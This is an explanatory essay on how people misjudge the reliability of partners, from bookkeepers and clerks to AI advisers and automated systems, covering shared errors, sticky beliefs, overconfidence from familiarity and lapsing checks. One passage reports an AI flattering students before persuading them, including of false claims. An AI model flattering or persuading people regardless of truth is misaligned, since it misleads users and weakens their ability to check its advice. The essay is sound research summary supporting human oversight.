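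| How often Peter is right | Agreement with good adviser | Agreement with bad adviser | Likelihood ratio, one agreement | Likelihood ratio, ten agreements in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | about 360 |
| 80% | 74% | 50% | 1.5 | about 50 |
| 55% | 54% | 50% | 1.1 | about 2 |
| 40% | 42% | 50% | 0.8 | about 0.2 |

If Peter is always right, agreement is as informative as feedback. If he is right little more than half the time, he learns almost nothing even from ten agreements in a row, and if he is usually wrong, an adviser who keeps agreeing with him is probably a bad one. Peter can feel sure without being right often enough to belong in the upper rows. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students were wrong on 45% of the questions they answered with at least 90% confidence, which corresponds to the row for 55%. The researchers deliberately chose questions that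 people tend to get wrong, so confidence is probably a better guide in everyday matters.

Real knowledge offers some protection. Across the four experiments, the AI was about equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were 50% confident. When they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive for true claims, almost entirely because people who were confident and correct were harder to persuade. But people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the AI in general.

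Partial knowledge can also be enough to judge a partner if the partner's answers are detailed. In experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), which Jones and colleagues discuss, participants estimated the dates of historical events and received an adviser's estimate with a range around it. They learned to distinguish good advisers from bad ones without ever seeing the true dates. An adviser who dates the signing of the United States constitution to 1450, or to somewhere between 1100 and 2020, plainly doesn't know when it happened. If the adviser says 1778, someone who dimly remembers that it was in the late eighteenth century will recognise that this is close. Advice on a choice between two answers is much less informative, since a bad adviser will agree with anyone half the time. Similarly, Peter might notice that a monthly sales figure was ten times too high, but not that his bookkeeper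 had applied the wrong one of two tax rates.

### When both parties make the same mistake

The table applies only if Peter and his adviser make their mistakes independently, and often they don't. Suppose Peter and his bookkeeper both learned about business expenses from the same outdated guide, which wrongly lists client dinners as deductible. Peter looks over 20 expenses, four of which are client dinners, and agrees with the bookkeeper about all 20. Judged by how often Peter agrees with him, the bookkeeper is 100% reliable, but he got only 80% right.

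Suppose a more careful bookkeeper handles the same 20 expenses and gets them all right. Peter will disagree with her about the four dinners and conclude that she is right only 80% of the time. Judging by agreement, he will prefer the worse bookkeeper. Checking more expenses this way will make him more certain, because he and the worse bookkeeper will agree about every client dinner.

Shared mistakes also mislead people who work with machines. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players had two AI teammates. In one part of the game, the players settled on an answer, looked at both AIs' suggestions and then gave a final answer. When the players' first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. The agreement reassured them, although the AI had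 just made the same mistake. AI models learn largely from what people have written, so they may pick up common misconceptions and agree with people who hold them.

A partner's stated confidence can also be a poor substitute for feedback. In the same tournaments, when players and AIs disagreed, relying on the AI's stated confidence would have identified the right answer about as often as chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The players were also poor at judging the AIs' explanations. They tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, but sound reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right.

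Flattery may influence people too. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, students gave in more often when the AI had begun by flattering them. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. Either way, flattery is not evidence that the advice is correct, and a partner who wants to mislead can flatter as much as necessary.

### Beliefs that stay put after feedback

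Even when people get feedback, their stated beliefs often don't change. In the data that Biswas and colleagues analysed, participants used a slider to say how likely the AI was to be right in future. After feedback, 67.3% of the 7,200 answers did not change, and another 9% changed by less than five percentage points.

On average, these beliefs moved about half as far as the updating formula recommends. This average combines two patterns. Most answers didn't move at all, and those that did moved about 95% as far as the formula recommends. Biswas and colleagues call this division the "belief update gate". They caution that the 95% figure comes partly from looking only at answers that moved, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they start.

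An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the participant's belief stayed the same, either. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right 90% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten observations. One more success should raise the estimate to 91%, but few people would bother to move a slider by one point. A failure should lower it to 82%, which is more worth reporting. The data partly fit this explanation, since answers changed more often when the outcome was further from what the participant had expected. Tiredness could also have kept answers the same.

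Some participants never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy within any of the three sets of tasks. Their initial estimates were about as far from the true accuracy as everyone else's, and the outcomes they saw were about as surprising. By the end of a set, they were still off by about 30 percentage points on average, while the others were off by about 21. These participants may have learned nothing, or they may have learned something without moving the slider. The experiments with the AI adviser partly avoid this problem because they also recorded whose answer people chose, and feedback clearly changed that choice.

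### Distrust that never gets tested

Missing feedback can also keep trust too low. A manager who once had a dishonest bookkeeper may do her own books from then on. She will never work with the honest bookkeepers she could have hired, so nothing will correct her view that bookkeepers steal.

The experiments in which people could send money to a stranger provide evidence of such pessimism. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two early studies with this game. In one, participants thought there was a 45% chance that their partner would return money, but 79% of partners did. In the other, they thought the chance was 59%, but 90% did. Fetchenhauer and colleagues also ran the game in 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank. In every seminar, the managers underestimated how trustworthy people were by at least 15%.

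Lopsided feedback explains part of this, but one result from the video experiment needs a further explanation. *The Trust Gap* reports that 120 participants each had €7.50 to keep or risk. Some learned what a stranger did only if they sent him money. They remained too pessimistic, even though they saw how the strangers they trusted behaved. Suppose one of them trusted 28 of the 56 strangers, and 21 of the 28 shared the money. From what he saw alone, he should think that 75% of people are trustworthy. If he assumes that the other 28 would all have kept the money, he gets 21 out of 56, or 38%. Filling in unseen outcomes this way, which is called constructivist coding, could therefore explain the result, although the experiment did not test it.

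Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* summarises a rival explanation as "better safe than sorry". People may underestimate others because misplaced trust tends to do more harm than a missed opportunity. This might explain where the pessimism comes from, but complete feedback removed it in the participants who saw every stranger's decision.

People don't always act on their pessimism, so they sometimes get evidence that could correct it. Given what participants expected of their partners and the odds they would accept in a lottery, only 30% should have sent the money, but 64% did in one study and 56% in the other. Dunning and colleagues attribute this to a social norm against insulting a stranger by implying that he is dishonest.

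Distrust can also lead to experiences that seem to confirm it. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite research by Stavrova and others that followed nearly 20,000 Americans for four years. Cynical people were more likely to experience disrespect, and those experiences made them more cynical. They were right that people treated them badly, but their cynicism may have been part of the reason.

People can lose trust in machines in a similar way. In another part of the trivia tournaments, AI teammates could answer questions without consulting the players, and a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI immediately answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the players asked to mute the AI at once. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting earned eight of the nine teams more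 points than leaving their AIs on would have. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and missed points that its AIs would have won. Players couldn't see what a muted AI would have answered on those questions, but they still saw its suggestions in the other part of the game, so they could discover that they had misjudged it. People who stop using a machine after one bad answer see no more of its answers, so they can't find out whether they misjudged it.

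## Why knowing someone raises confidence more than accuracy

Peter may feel he can do without feedback because he knows his bookkeeper so well, but what he knows could also be true of a thief. In five years Peter has met the man's wife, heard about his mother's illness and seen him drive back to the office to return a borrowed stapler. If someone asked whether the bookkeeper might be stealing, Peter would say no without hesitating.

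In *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, Swann and Gill (1997) suggest that this kind of certainty comes from having a richer impression of someone, one with more information that fits together better. As people get to know someone, their impression becomes richer and answers to questions about the person come to mind more easily. People take this ease as a sign that the answers are right. But a detail can enrich an impression without having anything to do with the question. Someone who learns that a new boyfriend gives to charity and goes to church may become surer that he has had few sexual partners, because all three seem to belong to a moral character. *On the Genesis of Confidence* (Gill, Swann and Silvera, 1998) gives an example closer to Peter's case. A man is sure that his business partner is honest because the partner attends his church, returns borrowed office equipment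 and is devoted to his family, but the partner is stealing from the company.

### Couples and roommates

Swann and Gill recruited 80 dating couples at the University of Texas but used only 57 in most analyses, mainly because they excluded couples who lived together. One member of each couple answered questionnaires about sexual history, self-esteem, abilities and favourite activities. The other predicted those answers and estimated how likely the predictions were to be right. Average confidence was about 80% on every questionnaire.

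On three of the four questionnaires, confident people were not reliably more accurate than doubtful ones. On the fourth, about self-esteem, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.53. The researchers then compared both with the length of the relationship and with involvement, a score based on questions such as how much people loved their partner. In the table, 0 means no link and 1 would be a very strong one. Only figures of 0.28 or more are too large to put down to chance.

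| Questionnaire | Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Involvement and confidence | Involvement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual history | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Self-esteem | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Abilities | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Activities | −0.15 | −0.06 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

People who were more involved in their relationships were more confident on all four questionnaires, but not reliably more accurate on any of them. A second measure of accuracy did show a clear benefit of involvement on the activities questionnaire. The evidence about relationship length is weaker. Longer relationships went with greater confidence only on the sexual history questionnaire, where the link with accuracy was not much weaker. That analysis included only 46 couples, so it could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy.

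People also greatly overestimated their accuracy. On average, they believed they had matched their partner's exact answer for about 22 of the 37 activities, but they had matched 11. Random guessing would have produced about five matches, so they did know something about their partners. But some of what they knew would have applied to almost any student. Swann and Gill found that the predictions about activities had an average correlation of 0.57 with the real partner's answers and 0.28 with those of a randomly chosen stranger.

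Couples who feel they hardly know each other may split up early, which could make people in long relationships look more confident. To rule this out, Swann and Gill followed 40 students who had not known their roommates before moving in together. The students predicted their roommates' answers at the start of the semester and again six weeks later. Their average confidence rose from 63% to 70%. Accuracy, measured as the average correlation between predicted and real answers, rose from 0.42 to 0.47, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who talked more with their roommates, spent more time with them and liked them better were more confident on every questionnaire but no more accurate. With only 40 students, the study can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy over six weeks, but the gain in confidence was clear.

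People are also overconfident when they predict what someone will do, rather than how they will answer a questionnaire. In *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990) asked people which of two options a particular person would choose, in situations that included everyday behaviour and staged laboratory events. Participants were overconfident in predicting both their roommates and people they had interviewed. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 percent in this research and a companion study, which together covered more than 10,000 judgements.

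Participants were especially likely to be overconfident when their predictions went against what most people do. Knowing someone may encourage such predictions by giving reasons to think that person is an exception. Suppose 80% of students would lend a classmate their notes, but a student predicts that her roommate would refuse because she is so competitive. For 70% confidence to be justified, that degree of competitiveness would have to be about nine times as common among students who would refuse as among those who would lend (a likelihood ratio of nine), and few personal impressions are that informative.

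### How a rich impression creates certainty

The length of a relationship is only a rough guide to how rich an impression is, so Swann and Gill measured richness more directly in a third study. They gave 55 people in dating relationships five minutes to describe their partner's personality. Judges rated how much information each description contained and how well that information fit together, and a computer timed how quickly people predicted their partner's answers. People in longer or more involved relationships had richer impressions, and people with richer impressions were more confident. Once Swann and Gill controlled for richness, length and involvement no longer helped explain confidence. But this study did not measure accuracy, and it could not show that richness causes confidence.

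The experiments by Gill and colleagues provide better evidence of cause. Students watched a videotaped interview with a stranger and then judged the person's abilities and sexual history. In one version, some students heard only about the stranger's background and career plans, while others also heard answers to 15 questions about attitudes and habits. The extra answers raised average confidence from 51% to 70% but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Because the students were judging what the stranger was really like, the result does not depend on predicting questionnaire answers.

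In another experiment, students became more confident without learning anything more about the person they were judging. They first spent five minutes writing about the meaning of either "ambition" or "intelligence", in what they believed was a separate study. Everyone then watched the same man on video. Students were surer of their judgement of him on the trait they had defined than on the other trait. Thinking about a word makes a judgement that uses it come more easily. Gill and colleagues suggest that repeatedly recalling an impression may have the same effect. If so, Peter may become surer of his bookkeeper's honesty just by telling his friends about it.

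Swann and Gill argued that uninformative details may enrich an impression as much as informative ones. The later experiments support a more limited claim. Students read a few facts about a woman called Lisa, rated her personality and gave their confidence in each rating. Some then read six more facts, and everyone rated her again.

| Further facts about Lisa | Example | Rise in confidence about her kindness | Rise in confidence about her intelligence |
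|---|---|---|---|
| None | | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Plainly irrelevant | She lives within walking distance of the campus | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Seemingly relevant | She enjoys renting old films with friends | 13 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Relevant | She spent the summer helping to build houses for disadvantaged people | 29 percentage points | 26 percentage points |

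The students ignored facts that plainly had nothing to do with kindness or intelligence, and relevant facts affected them most. Only the facts in the third row misled them. A panel of seven graduate students had judged these facts uninformative about both traits, yet the students who rated Lisa became more confident after reading them. Their ratings did not become more extreme, so they were surer of much the same opinion. This is closer to overprecision than to overestimation. Likewise, Peter would not trust his bookkeeper more for living near the office, but he might for being punctual and polite, because those seem like the habits of an honest man.

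Just believing that one has information may be enough to raise confidence. Gill and colleagues describe an experiment by Yzerbyt and others in which people who wrongly believed they had received subliminal information about someone were more confident in their judgements than people who did not believe this.

Meeting someone in person can increase overconfidence. In Kausel (2016), people responsible for hiring decisions predicted how well candidates would do in a job. Those who had information from an unstructured interview as well as test scores were more overconfident than those who had only the scores. An interviewer learns many things that seem relevant, such as whether a candidate is relaxed and speaks well, and may give them too much weight. In a separate betting competition among students, the more overconfident participants won less.

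### Honesty and other hidden facts

Peter's main concern is whether his bookkeeper is honest, and people are poor at judging honesty. The National Communication Association's review of lie detection research gives an average accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Police officers are no better at detecting lies than students.

During the AIDS epidemic, American health officials advised people to know their sexual partners. Swann, Silvera and Proske (1995), in *On "Knowing Your Partner"*, tested whether getting to know someone helps people judge whether that person is telling the truth. In the first study, 103 students each asked a student of the opposite sex eight questions about risky behaviour, such as how often the person used condoms. Half of the answers were lies, and the questioners knew to expect some. The questioners judged 51.9% of the answers correctly but thought they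 had judged 70% correctly.

Some of the students first talked with the person for ten minutes about ordinary topics such as courses and hobbies. Compared with the other students, they liked the person more and felt they knew him or her better, but they were no better at detecting lies.

Most errors came from believing lies. The students accepted 68% of the answers as true, so they recognised 70% of the true answers but only 34% of the lies. In ordinary life, the same tendency can make people look like good judges. If Peter believes everything his bookkeeper says, and 95 of every 100 statements are true, he will be right 95% of the time without ever detecting a lie.

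Confidence can also outgrow accuracy in relationships much longer than ten minutes, even though a wife might recognise signs in her husband that a stranger would miss. Swann and colleagues cite several studies, including one by McCornack and Parks (1986), in which people became more confident of detecting a partner's lies as the relationship grew closer, while their ability stayed the same or declined. They also cite an earlier study as a possible exception. They explain the general pattern by arguing that people who trust a partner more become less watchful.

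In the second study, Swann and colleagues asked whether innocuous information about a person can make a hidden danger seem less likely. Each of 157 students watched a video of one person, was then told that half of the people in the set of videos had HIV, and estimated the probability that the person they had seen was infected. The main comparison involved a woman who had HIV. Students who saw only a two-second picture of her gave an average estimate of 50%, the right estimate given what they had been told. Those who looked at the same picture for a minute also averaged 50%, but those who watched her talk for a minute about her background and interests averaged 36%.

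A fall from 50% to 36% would be justified only if a woman without HIV were about 1.75 times as likely to make these remarks as a woman with it. Swann and colleagues checked for this by asking 39 other people whether each remark made infection seem more or less likely. They cut two doubtful remarks, about growing up in a small town and having an upper-middle-class family, and showed the shortened video to a new group, whose answers did not differ from those of the first. The students had apparently assumed that a woman who seemed familiar was probably healthy. Their estimates moved in the wrong direction, so richer information can make people overestimate a person's safety as well as feel too sure of their estimates.

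Direct evidence had surprisingly little influence. Other students saw the woman describe, in tears, how she had caught the virus and how it had changed her life. They put the probability at only 65%, and students who had also heard about her background and interests put it at 60%. The students may have suspected she was acting, since they knew they were in an experiment.

Long experience of a subject does not always help people judge hidden facts, either. Aloni and Bernieri (2004), in *Is Love Blind?*, showed students one-minute clips of 25 couples and asked how much each person loved the other. Students who had been in longer relationships were more confident, but their judgements did not match the couples' own ratings any better. The average student did no better than chance. The couples were chatting about things they enjoyed doing together, so the clips may have contained few signs of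 love.

### When character outweighs conduct

A strong belief about someone's character can also affect what people learn from the evidence they do receive. Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005) studied this with a trust game similar to the one in which people could send $10 to a stranger. Participants first read about three fictional partners. One description suggested a good character, one a bad character and one nothing in particular. All three partners then shared equally often, but participants kept trusting the "good" partner more than the others.

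Some of this difference could be reasonable, because a description of someone's past conduct is evidence too. Suppose a player starts with an estimate of 80% for the good partner and 40% for the bad one, and each estimate counts as much as ten games. If each partner then shares in 10 of 20 games, the updating formula gives 60% and 47%. The gap should narrow from 40 percentage points to 13.

Brain scans suggested that participants were learning less than they should from the games. Activity in the caudate nucleus, a region involved in learning from rewards, normally differs between good and bad outcomes. It differed clearly with the neutral partner, only weakly with the bad one and not at all with the good one. Brain activity is indirect evidence of what someone has learned, but it fits the choices participants made. Similarly, if Peter came across a payment to a supplier he had never heard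 of, he might assume there was a good explanation and not ask for it, because he is sure the bookkeeper is honest.

Fareri and colleagues (2015) ran a similar game with real friends. Each of 26 participants played with a close friend, a stranger and a computer, and the researchers arranged for all three to return money equally often. Participants sent money to the friend most often. The researchers suggest that people find it more rewarding when a friend returns the money than when a stranger does. Players may also mind less if a friend keeps it, and some philosophers argue that friends owe each other trust beyond the evidence. Since participants could have favored the friend for these reasons without misjudging them, the study is better evidence that friendship increases reliance than that it distorts beliefs.

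### What familiarity improves

Getting to know someone does improve accuracy on some measures. Biesanz, West and Millevoi (2007), in *What do you learn about someone over time?*, tested whether people who had known someone longer described that person's personality more like the person described it themselves. According to the psychologist Kenny, they found small but statistically significant increases in agreement. The study compared different people at one point in time rather than following the same people over time. Swann and Gill warn that such comparisons can exaggerate learning, because people may end relationships in which they misread each other.

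Most of the learning may also happen early. In Kenny's model, two people's judgements of the same stranger correlate at about 0.20, entirely because of shared stereotypes. The correlation rises towards a limit of 0.40 as they observe the person, and most of that rise happens within the first few actions. *Longitudinal Changes in Consensus as a Function of Acquaintance* reports that first-year students who judged their dormmates four times in a year felt better acquainted over time but did not agree more about one another's personalities. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but if their judgements had all been getting more accurate, they should also have become more alike.

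New information can help people learn more about someone they already know well. Chicago Booth, a business school, summarises experiments in which people tried to predict things like which activities their spouse would prefer. They expected to do better by imagining the other person's point of view, but asking was much more effective. Asking works for preferences because a spouse usually has no reason to hide them. Peter would learn less by asking his bookkeeper whether he steals, because a bookkeeper who steals has a reason to lie.

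Confidence may also be good for a relationship even if it is unfounded. Swann and Gill suggest that people feel comfortable when they think they know what to expect from those around them. They add that a person may never find out about a partner's misconduct and so never be distressed by it. But an employer who never discovers an employee's misconduct can still lose money from it.

The benefits of familiarity are easier to see in teamwork. In a flight-simulator study for NASA in the 1980s, Foushee and colleagues compared crews who had just spent several days flying together with rested crews who had not. The crews who had flown together were more tired but made fewer serious errors. Kanki and Foushee later analysed recordings from the study and traced much of the difference to better communication. A US National Transportation Safety Board review of 37 major airline accidents between 1978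 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part also suggests that familiarity helps. Where data were available, 73% of the accidents happened on the crew's first day together and 44% on their first flight. But airlines change crews often, so these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of safe flights also had newly formed crews. Crews who know each other well may also monitor each other less.

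A crew can improve in this way because flying together provides constant feedback. If a captain misunderstands a co-pilot's brief remark, one of them will usually notice within seconds, and both will know better next time. A single trip gives many chances to correct such misunderstandings. Swann and Gill make a similar point about couples, who often need to predict only how a partner will behave in their presence. They did not measure this kind of prediction, which may be much easier.

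Peter has had this kind of feedback about some things. His bookkeeper once told him that the accounts were "nearly finished", and Peter believed him and ended up going to a meeting at the bank without them. He now knows not to take that phrase literally. He has also learned to put urgent requests in writing, and he can tell from a one-word reply that the bookkeeper has too much to do. He judges these matters better than any newcomer, and an auditor might do well to consult him about them. But he has never had the chance to be proved wrong about whether the suppliers exist, whether the bookkeeper uses the right tax rules, or how the bookkeeper would handle an emergency that comes once in twenty years. An auditor who had never met the bookkeeper could learn more about the suppliers in an afternoon than Peter has in five years.

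## How checking lapses when nothing goes wrong

People often check a new partner's work carefully at first and then check it less and less. Each check that finds no problem makes a failure seem less likely, so the next check seems less worthwhile. But many failures are found only by checking, so people who check less find fewer of them, and the partner looks better than before.

Suppose Joan hires a clerk to enter suppliers' invoices. Checking an invoice takes $2 worth of her time and catches any mistake. An uncaught mistake costs her $100. The clerk gets 5% of invoices wrong, so without checks, mistakes would cost an average of $5 per invoice. Joan therefore saves $3 per invoice by checking them all. Checking saves money as long as the clerk's error rate is above 2%.

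Joan doesn't know the failure rate, so she estimates it as

(failures + 1) / (tasks + 2)

This is the usual updating formula with a starting estimate of one half and a weight of two. She stops checking when her estimate drops below 2%. The table shows what happens while every invoice comes back clean.

| Clean invoices in a row | Joan's estimate of the failure rate | Apparent gain from the next check, after its cost | Chance of such a run with this clerk |
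|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $48 | 100% |
| 8 | 10% | $8 | 66% |
| 18 | 5% | $3 | 40% |
| 31 | 3% | $1 | 20% |
| 49 | just under 2% | slightly below zero | 8% |

About 8% of people who hired this clerk would find no mistakes in the first 49 invoices and stop checking. Another 2% or so would find a mistake or two early on and stop later, after a long enough run of clean invoices. Both groups would then lose an average of $3 per invoice compared with someone who kept checking. If only checking reveals mistakes, they will see nothing afterwards that shows they were wrong to stop.

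An unlucky run of early mistakes does much less damage. If Joan finds three mistakes in the first ten invoices, she will put the failure rate at 33%, which is far too high. But she will keep checking, and later invoices will bring her estimate down towards 5%. Her distrust would last only if she stopped using clerks altogether.

Some mistakes surface without a check. If the detection probability is 5%, Joan will hear of a mistake about once in every 400 unchecked invoices. Whether she starts checking again depends on how she has counted the invoices she didn't check. If she left them out, the new mistake raises her estimate to 3.8%, and she starts checking again. If she counted every uneventful invoice as a success, a mistake that surfaces 50 or more invoices after she stopped will leave her estimate below 2%. She will treat it as a rare slip by a clerk with an excellent record, most of which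 she never checked.

### Why people stop too soon

Joan's formula gives every mistake its full weight, but people who learn about a risk from experience often act as if rare events were less likely than they are. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared people who read a description of a gamble with people who had to learn about it by trying it. The researchers point out that nobody deciding whether to back up a hard drive gets a summary of the possible outcomes and their odds.

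One of their problems is close to Joan's decision. Participants chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss, which is slightly better on average, corresponds to checking. Of the people who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by drawing sample outcomes. In an earlier study by Barron and Erev (2003), people who faced the same choice repeatedly took the risk 60% of the time.

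Small samples may explain part of this, rather than any error in how people weigh what they have seen. Participants in the 2004 experiment typically drew only seven or eight outcomes from each option. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this explanation to Fox and Hadar, but argue that people underweight rare events even without sampling error.

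The two explanations have similar consequences for someone supervising a partner. People may have had too little experience to see a failure, or they may have seen one and given it too little weight. They may also rely mainly on recent experience. If Joan judges the clerk by the last ten invoices, she will find no mistakes 60% of the time, even though the clerk gets one in twenty wrong. She would then stop checking much sooner than the formula recommends.

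Skipping a check also has an immediate reward. The psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt used the term "learned carelessness" for what happens when people repeatedly save effort by taking a shortcut and nothing bad follows. They come to believe that all is well and will stay that way, and they stop looking for signs of danger. When Joan skips a check, she saves $2, and 19 times out of 20 there was no mistake to find. If she never learns of the mistakes she misses, skipping will seem to have worked every time. When she does check, she usually finds nothing, so checking feels like a waste most of the time, even if it is worthwhile.

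People can also learn the wrong lesson from a failure they notice, if it happens to do no harm. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied such near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants rated the manager of an unmanned space mission about as highly when the mission had escaped disaster by luck as when it had simply succeeded, and much higher than when it had failed. In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who had heard that the rover came through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same figure for the probability of damage.

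Suppose that three of the last 50 payments went to the wrong account, and the bank happened to return the money each time. If Joan counts only the mistakes that cost her money, she counts none, estimates a failure rate of 1.9%, and stops checking. But the returned payments are still evidence that the clerk makes mistakes, and counting all three raises her estimate to 7.7%. If banks return half of such payments, the rate of costly mistakes is about 3.8%, and she should keep checking.

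Whether a near miss should make Joan check more depends on whether something reliable prevented the harm or she was just lucky. If the bank always returned misdirected payments, the mistakes would cost very little, and she could reasonably ignore them. But she can't tell whether she was lucky unless she asks what prevented the harm.

### Complacency in the laboratory

*Complacency* here means checking a partner less than its failure rate and the consequences of failure warrant. Automation researchers took the word from aviation, where investigators used it for crews who had stopped monitoring their instruments closely. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they described as the first experimental evidence that such complacency affects performance.

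Participants ran a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the system missed a malfunction, the participant was supposed to notice and correct it. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed at about 88% or about 56% throughout. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes.

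Participants whose system varied in reliability caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those whose system's reliability stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent, while changes in reliability had kept them watching.

In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges. They caught nearly all of the malfunctions that the system missed, whether its reliability varied or not. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and participants missed them only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Joan is more like the participants in the first experiment, since she has to run a firm as well as check invoices.

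In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later research and found complacency in both beginners and experts. They reported that practice alone did not remove it. They explained how it builds up using the idea of learned carelessness, in which operators become careless because failing to check a reliable machine usually has no consequences. This is one reason some training programmes include deliberate failures.

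The 1993 experiment fits the loop between trust and checking only partly. Its participants lost track of a machine within minutes rather than years. Some of them had a machine that missed almost half of the malfunctions, so a long run of success cannot explain why those participants missed so many. A machine that always behaves the same way may also let people settle into a routine of rarely looking at it. The researchers also measured how many failures people caught, not how often they looked, and a careful person who looks away for five seconds at the wrong moment can miss a failure that someone less careful happens to see.

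### When it is right to stop checking

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not show that the person was complacent. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even a person who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. If a machine rarely fails, it is sensible to check it rarely, and there is no reason to check one that never fails. To show complacency, researchers must work out how often a person should check and then show that people check less often than that.

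In Joan's case, the objection holds when the clerk's failure rate is below 2%. Suppose the clerk gets 1% of invoices wrong. Over 100 invoices, checking costs her $200 and prevents one $100 mistake on average, so she is better off not checking. Skipping the checks is not careless, though anyone who sees the mistake when it eventually happens will probably say it was.

If the clerk gets 5% of invoices wrong, the objection fails and Joan is complacent. But she may have seen the same 49 clean invoices in both cases. Complacency in this sense is therefore a mismatch between how much a person checks and how much checking the partner's work needs, and it need not involve laziness or bad reasoning.

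The right amount of checking also depends on the stakes. If a mistake cost $1,000 instead of $100, checking would pay at any failure rate above 0.2%, and Joan would need 499 clean invoices in a row before she stopped. A clerk who got 5% wrong would have practically no chance of producing such a run. But a clerk who got 0.5% wrong, whom Joan should also keep checking, would produce one about 8% of the time. Higher stakes make the test longer, but a clerk somewhat worse than the limit can still pass it.

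Joan's own rule also has her stop checking slightly too soon, because it treats a check only as a way to catch the next mistake. After 49 clean invoices, another check costs $2 and prevents an expected loss of $1.96, an apparent waste of about four cents. But the check has about a 2% chance of finding a mistake, which would raise her estimate of the mistake rate to 3.8% and the expected gain from each later check to about $1.85. That chance is worth nearly four cents for every invoice still to come, so the extra check is worthwhile if at least two more invoices will follow it. The argument for stopping is therefore strongest near the end of a working relationship, when few invoices remain on which to use what she learns from a check.

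She should also not be very sure that stopping was right. If she initially considered every failure rate equally likely, then after 49 clean invoices there is still a 36% chance that the clerk's true rate is above 2%, in which case she will keep losing money. An occasional check would cost little and might reveal the error, so the objection is a much better argument for checking a good partner rarely than for never checking.

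In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. They calculated how people in a multi-task flight simulation should divide their attention, and penalized departures from that pattern. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than others, which seems to support the charge of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

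This result depends on the model's definition of efficiency. According to the model, people should sample the gauges the same way however reliable the automation is, but in Joan's case the best amount of checking depends heavily on the failure rate. The same person can therefore be complacent by one reasonable standard and not by another, so a researcher has to defend the standard as well as the measurements.

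The objection may also apply to the 1993 experiment. When participants had only the gauges to watch, looking at them didn't distract from other tasks, and they caught almost every failure. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, each look took attention away from those tasks, so they might reasonably have looked less often. But participants with variable automation had the same other tasks and still caught 82% of the failures. The others could probably have caught more than 33%, unless the extra watching would have harmed their steering or fuel management too much.

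### Teams that trust each other

Colleagues can stop checking one another too. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004), Claus Langfred studied 71 self-managing teams of MBA students. Such teams have no supervisor to inspect the work, so members have to monitor one another. He found that members monitored one another less in teams with more trust.

Teams performed worst when members monitored each other little and had a lot of autonomy, meaning they decided for themselves how to do their parts. In teams with less autonomy, members had to work together, so they would have noticed many problems without deliberately checking. A student who writes her section of a report alone for three weeks may misunderstand the assignment, and if her teammates trust her and never ask to see a draft, they won't find out until the night before the deadline.

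Langfred also measured performance, which helps to answer Moray and Inagaki. Low monitoring can be a sensible response to good colleagues, but if that were the whole explanation, the trusting and independent teams should have done at least as well as the others. They did worse, which suggests they were checking too little. However, Langfred did not assign teams their levels of trust or independence, so another difference between the teams may explain part of the result. The study also used student teams, which last for months rather than years.

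Checking a colleague's work, unlike checking a machine's, can cause offense. If Joan checks the clerk's invoices after he has done a year of good work, he may take it as an accusation. Dunning and colleagues found that people send money to strangers partly to avoid implying that the strangers are dishonest, and it must be harder still to imply this about a friend. Checking can therefore become more awkward as a working relationship becomes closer. People who dread the conversation may stop checking even when they still think a mistake is fairly likely.

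### Supervising coding agents

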